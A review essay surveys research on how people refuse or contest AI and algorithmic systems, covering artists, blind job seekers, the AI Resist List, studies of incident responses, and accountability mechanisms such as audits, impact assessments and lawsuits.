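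The artists and their communities also tried to keep AI images out of shared spaces. People looked for signs such as the wrong number of fingers and publicly accused whoever had posted the picture. Sometimes they accused artists who had drawn the work themselves. Some fan artists now record time-lapse videos of themselves drawing, or choose a more distinctive style, to defend themselves against such accusations. A collective refusal needs enforcement, and in this case the enforcement also harmed some of the artists it was supposed to protect.

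Taylor and colleagues don't claim that the group represents queer artists in general. The group also provides little evidence about refusing under pressure at work, since only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art. That artist, a game developer, never used generative AI either. Another participant expected managers to cut a deadline from a week to two days because the new tools are faster. An employee with that deadline would find it much harder to refuse than someone who crochets presents for friends.

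### Blind job seekers and refusal that isn't quite a choice

Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, interviewed 17 people, seven employed and ten unemployed, between June and September 2024. Several tried to beat employers' screening software with tools of their own. One pasted job adverts into a word-cloud generator to see which words to repeat in a cover letter, and another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. Like the delivery riders who game their apps, these applicants were trying to get through the system rather than refuse it.

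Others avoided AI, which Imteyaz and colleagues call "strategic refusal". In the clearest case, a participant would not use AI to apply for jobs because they didn't want employers to use it on them and hoped to help set a standard. They feared that software would reject anyone who said they couldn't drive, while a person reading the application might still call them for an interview.

The label fits the other quoted cases less well. One person got a job through informational interviews, with a relative's help on the résumé, and had been "astounded" by AI the one time they tried it. Another hadn't found AI useful, and noted that job sites have built-in matching algorithms whether applicants want them or not. People may avoid a tool out of protest, habit or lack of interest, and these interviews support protest as the reason for only some of those who avoided AI.

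Imteyaz and colleagues point out that a sighted person who turns down an AI tool can still use the rest of the application system, whereas a blind person may be turning down a tool that never worked properly with their screen reader, so their refusal is "entangled with exclusion". One participant relied on LinkedIn because another large job site was hard to use with a screen reader. Someone who refused on principle and someone who couldn't get past the first form would look the same in a company's usage figures. Imteyaz and colleagues suggest that employers treat opt-outs and abandoned applications as signs of an accessibility failure. This would help people the form shut out, but it would also treat a protest against AI screening as a request for a better form.

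The participant who refused on principle was unemployed and had applied for more than 20 jobs in the past year. Nothing shows that avoiding AI kept them from getting any of those jobs. But they took all the risk, and employers could go on screening applications as before.

### The AI Resist List

Refusals like these rarely appear in AI incident databases, which record harms. In May 2026 the journalist Karen Hao and several research groups launched the *AI Resist List*, a public database of responses. According to Hao's announcement, quoted in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (spitevillage, 2026), it had roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight "Possible Futures", projects that try to build something different. The database sorts its entries by which of nine supports of the AI industry they put pressure on, such as data, labour, funding and surveillance.

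Molnar (2026), whose research lab helped build the list, describes how the team worked in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*. Two journalists with experience of migration and borders did the first round of research. The team contacted every initiative before publication and included no group without its consent. It made one exception, for an individual it couldn't reach but whose case a lawsuit had documented at length. Among entries tied to a region, nearly six in ten come from the "Global Majority", roughly the world outside the rich Western countries.

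The entries range from lawsuits over data centres to jokes. In Quilicura, a working-class municipality on the edge of Santiago, residents built a website that looked like a chatbot and answered the questions themselves. In 12 hours they replied to 25,000 prompts from 68 countries. They wanted users to think about what they give up, and who loses out, when they ask a machine. In California, mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente spent one day of a five-day hunger strike protesting against the future role of AI in their patients' care. Their protest comes close to second-hand refusal, and it demanded a lot of the workers.

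Many entries are not refusals in James and colleagues' sense. A Japanese union asked a labour commission to make IBM disclose the AI data it used to set wages, and the two sides settled in the union's favour. Molnar finds that the most basic demand across the list is to know what companies are building, with what resources and at whose expense. So people who resist often begin by demanding transparency, which James and colleagues rank below refusal.

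The list can't show how often resistance works, because its makers chose a sample to illustrate different approaches. Molnar says they don't claim that resistance always succeeds. Asking for consent was a sensible way to protect people, but it also affects who appears, since a claimant who quietly defies a welfare office, or a worker who secretly ignores an AI tool at the risk of losing their job, has good reason to stay off a public website.

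## What happens after people complain, and what accountability needs beyond audits

Two later studies cover many more cases than the three in Ganesh and Moss's abstract, although neither set out to test the article.

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, an open spreadsheet of AI failures and controversies. They read through the incidents and drew up a list of ten types of response from 200 that had a tangible result, such as a refund or a redesign. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, mark which responses had occurred in each incident and who had made them, using the incident's summary and linked articles. In a check on 200 incidents, the model matched human coding of the response 87% of the time and of who made it 79% of the time.

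| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Who did it most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the company or other perpetrator | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and government (220) |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Fine, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% | Regulators and government (101) |
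| Design change | 112 | 10.6% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and government (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Discontinuation | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

### Many statements, few fixes

Statements outnumber design changes by almost five to one. Xiao and colleagues class statements as "acknowledgment", even though the category includes denials. For example, when Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

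The model's mistakes make the smaller numbers fairly uncertain. A 13% error rate across all 1,060 incidents would mean about 138 errors, nearly three times the number of discontinuations. But even if all 138 had inflated the count of statements and another 138 had hidden design changes, statements would still be well ahead.

A bigger worry is that the repository relies mostly on news reports. Journalists routinely ask a company for comment, but they may never report it if the company quietly corrects its software six months later. Xiao and colleagues accept that they may have missed such changes, so the true gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

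The table also shows that AI companies made 109 of the 112 design changes and affected people made none. This fits Ganesh and Moss's account of complaints filtering up, but it is weak evidence for it. Only someone with access to a system can redesign it, so we would see much the same figure even if companies had done exactly what people asked.

Xiao and colleagues coded who took each action, not whose complaint prompted it. For example, users criticised the photo app FaceApp because its "hot" filter favoured European looks, and the company withdrew the filter. They coded the withdrawal as the company's action even though the pressure came from users. To show that a company had narrowed a complaint, someone would have to compare what people demanded with what the company changed.

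DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, studied what people do when an algorithm harms them. They sorted 169 responses from 96 cases into nine types, and asked whether each type protects people, puts pressure on those in control, or builds people's strength for later. Three of the nine types are forms of refusal: disabling a system, withholding data or labour from it, and feeding it misleading information. Uber and Lyft drivers, for instance, switched off their apps at the same time to fake a shortage and push up fares.

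DeVrio and colleagues classify the "small acts of refusal" in Wright's summary, such as using anonymous accounts, as withholding data. They think such acts mostly protect the person doing them, and put more pressure on a company when many people act together. They did not rate how well any response worked.

### Six ways institutions push back

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, come closer to comparing demands with results. They followed 43 cases in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable company or public body, through complaints, lawsuits, protests or campaigns. They call this "contestation" and use "resistance" only for evading or working around a system. They excluded manifestos and scholarly critiques, citing the Feminist Data Manifest-No as an example.

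Their study therefore tests demands better than it tests refusal. It would not include an artist who stops posting work online, because it covers refusal only where somebody turned it into a demand, as when Google employees called on the company to leave Project Maven, a military contract.

Pi and colleagues found six ways in which institutions responded:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misled a customer about fares, was a separate legal entity.
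- They denied or played down the harm. An official at the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of inventing her complaint about its chatbot, and backed down after others confirmed the problem.
- They restricted who could complain, and where. Arkansas argued that people whose home-care hours an algorithm had cut must finish the state's own appeals before going to court.
- They defended the algorithm, sometimes by blaming its users. After a false face recognition match led to the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work".
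- They kept information secret. Houston teachers could not examine the software that scored them because the method was proprietary.
- They made small concessions or delayed. Amazon appealed a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and carried on with the monitoring in the meantime.

Filtering up starts with a company accepting a complaint, but most of the institutions here fought the complaint first. The second response is also relevant to who decides what counts as a harm. The user described the chatbot accurately from the start, but the association accepted the account only after other people backed it up.

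Five factors helped explain how the cases ended. People did better when the harm was tangible and they could trace it to a particular decision. Coalitions and publicity also helped, as did a cheap alternative to the system and a court or regulator that could enforce a ruling. The fifth factor was how people framed the problem, for instance as one person's misfortune or as part of a pattern.

Pi and colleagues argue that a surplus of one factor can't make up for a lack of another. Two cases with well-documented harms and organised opponents had different results. Authors who sued Anthropic for using pirated books could rely on US copyright law, and won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion. European regulators fined the face recognition company Clearview AI, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. The five factors are plausible, but Pi and colleagues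 drew them from the same 43 cases they use them to explain, so nobody has yet shown that they predict the outcomes of new cases.

Outcomes were often partial. Some people got money or had their benefits restored while the system stayed in use. Conversely, Character.AI restricted minors' use of its chatbots before any of the families suing it had won anything. By a count of Pi and colleagues' case table, institutions abandoned a system in 16 of the 43 cases and made technical repairs in five. In Xiao and colleagues' data, design changes are more than twice as common as discontinuations. The ratios probably differ because Pi and colleagues took many of their cases from earlier research on abandoned systems, so campaigners cannot rely on either ratio to predict an outcome.

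### A-level grades and Idaho's care budgets

The quickest and slowest of these cases show how much depends on what an institution would have to do if it gave in.

In August 2020 the algorithm that set British A-level results lowered nearly 40% of grades. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Days later, after protests and legal threats, the government withdrew them and used teachers' assessments instead. The harm was easy to see, everyone knew who was responsible, and hundreds of thousands of families were paying attention. Above all, the teachers' assessments already existed, so the government could drop the algorithm and still give every pupil a grade.

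*K.W. v. Armstrong* began in 2012, when the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the formula that Idaho used to set care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes and many disabled people. The state said the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that this violated their right to due process, because people cannot properly contest a cut without knowing how officials arrived at it. The argument succeeded, and in a 2017 settlement Idaho agreed to replace the formula and improve appeals. The state did not complete these changes, and in March 2025 a court found its health department in contempt and appointed an official to oversee the work. It was still incomplete in 2026.

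According to *The Fall of an Algorithm*, the settlement guaranteed that people whose benefits the formula had cut would keep their original budgets. But to secure it, the plaintiffs' lawyers spent 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts.

Pi and colleagues attribute Idaho's slow progress to weak enforcement after the settlement. Weak enforcement surely contributed, but the two governments also faced very different tasks. Idaho had to build a new way of dividing up care money, and it saved nothing by hurrying. It's hard to say how much of the difference came from the pupils' protests and how much from having teachers' grades ready to use.

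The pupils' victory also came close to refusal. They got rid of the algorithm and teachers decided instead, whereas the usual design fix would have been a fairer version of it.

### When owners abandon a system

There was already evidence that campaigns can end this way. *The Fall of an Algorithm* examines 40 campaigns against algorithmic systems, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system in at least one place. The researchers picked well-documented cases from a range of fields, so this 60% share is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed.

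Most organisations that abandoned a system did so by choice, usually without explaining why. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool for screening child welfare calls, then dropped it two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Owners gave up consumer products sooner than government systems used on people who might not know about them. A customer can see a chatbot's bad advice, but a family under investigation may have no idea that software scored them.

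Stopping a system rarely helped the people it had already harmed. In most cases the owner did not reopen past decisions, although A-level students did receive new grades. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. The organisation that had developed the algorithm paid none of the settlement.

Abandoned systems also came back. After Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, its maker changed its name to Geolitica, and another police technology company later bought some of its intellectual property. A city's refusal of a product doesn't prevent other cities from buying it. This is a problem for refusal as well as repair, since even a complete local success may only move the harm elsewhere.

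### What New York City's hiring law leaves out

New York City's Local Law 144 deals with software that helps employers choose staff. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool and publish an independent audit of it for racial and gender bias. But as Xiao and colleagues point out, the law does not require them to correct what the audit finds. Suppose an audit shows that a tool passes 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women. An employer that publishes those figures has met the audit requirement and can go on using the tool. (Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but an applicant would have to bring a separate case.)

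A widely used definition by Mark Bovens, who studies how organisations answer for their conduct, describes accountability as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An audit under the New York law supplies some of the explanation, but nobody has to judge whether a 15-point gap is acceptable, and the law attaches no consequence to the gap itself.

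In *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues view the law more favourably, because it gives applicants information and lets them go to court when employers fail to publish it. They compare it with a 2022 settlement in which Meta paid a fine and agreed to rebuild its system for showing housing adverts, under court supervision. The settlement forced a correction, which the New York law does not do. But unlike the law, it gave users no new information and no right to sue, so the public was no better placed to challenge the company next time.

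### Impact assessments

Even an audit that employers had to act on would miss many harms. In *Assembling Accountability*, a report for Data & Society, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) make a point close to Ruha Benjamin's, that a system can do harm even when it works exactly as specified. For example, a face recognition app that correctly identifies strangers helps stalkers, but a technical audit would count each correct match as a success.

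Their alternative is the algorithmic impact assessment, modelled on the way governments assess the environmental effects of a new road or dam. It is meant to establish what a system does to people and who must remedy any harm. Moss and colleagues identify ten components that an assessment needs, including who carries it out, whether the public can read it and comment on it, and how people obtain redress. They don't recommend one arrangement for every system.

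They also distinguish an impact from a harm. An impact is something an assessor can measure, such as a difference in a hiring tool's error rates between men and women. The harm is that a woman unfairly loses a chance at a job. Assessors have to decide which measurements represent which harms, and if they choose poorly, their report can be reassuring even though the system is hurting people.

So an assessment is also what the article calls a knowledge project, and a company that writes its own assessment can define the harm much as it would with a design fix. Moss and colleagues warn that companies have strong economic reasons to keep the whole process in-house. They want affected communities to help decide how the process works before anyone chooses what to measure.

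The proposals for impact assessments and stronger rights in court come from Moss's papers with other co-authors, and their link to the 2022 article is an inference. They fit the article's criticism of who gets to define harm, but someone could accept that criticism and still think impact assessments are a waste of time.

### Who holds the regulator to account

Bovens's model has two parties, which leaves open what happens if the forum is weak. In *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), an earlier version of the paper on courts, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues worry that regulators who rely on companies to carry out oversight gradually adopt the companies' priorities. The paper therefore adds the public as a third party, which can challenge both the regulator and the company, mainly by suing.

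American environmental law is their model. Opponents of a development can argue in court that an assessment ignored an effect on them, that it measured the effect badly, or that the agency should have chosen a less harmful alternative. They also have a right to be heard when they argue for not building at all. Few algorithm audits offer anything similar, because auditors usually start with a system that somebody has already decided to use.

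People who sue over algorithms face several obstacles. US federal courts generally require a concrete injury to the particular person suing. Robert Williams could demand changes in how Detroit police use face recognition because they had wrongly arrested him, but a neighbourhood that objected to the biased photographs behind the software could not. Plaintiffs also need documents that companies hold, and experts whom a judge will accept. Black creators who accused YouTube of restricting their videos because of race lost partly because they could not show that the company meant to discriminate, and they had little access to information about how it made its decisions.

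Better access to documents would remove only some of these obstacles. In the Netherlands, drivers used European data protection law to make Uber and its competitor Ola disclose data about their pay, work assignments and suspensions. The data gave them evidence for later disputes, which they would still need to win.

The Idaho case shows the limits of relying on courts. The plaintiffs had an injury, good lawyers, a settlement and eventually a contempt ruling, and they were still waiting. *The Fall of an Algorithm* finds that passing a law to ban a type of system takes far less time than persuading a court that existing law forbids it. A legislature can also act before anyone is injured. In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city agencies from using face recognition and to require public approval for other surveillance tools. The vote followed a campaign by 26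 organisations that wanted to stop the technology before it spread.

Most systems will not provoke a campaign of that size. In a more modest effort, Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for Medicaid care before it began using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. Their review and a formal audit found systemic errors, and the state delayed the change. By October 2024 it had switched to the new algorithm, and fewer people lost coverage than first projected. The patients' advocates had influenced the system before it could hurt anyone, which rarely happens in the other cases, but the state still decided whether to use it.
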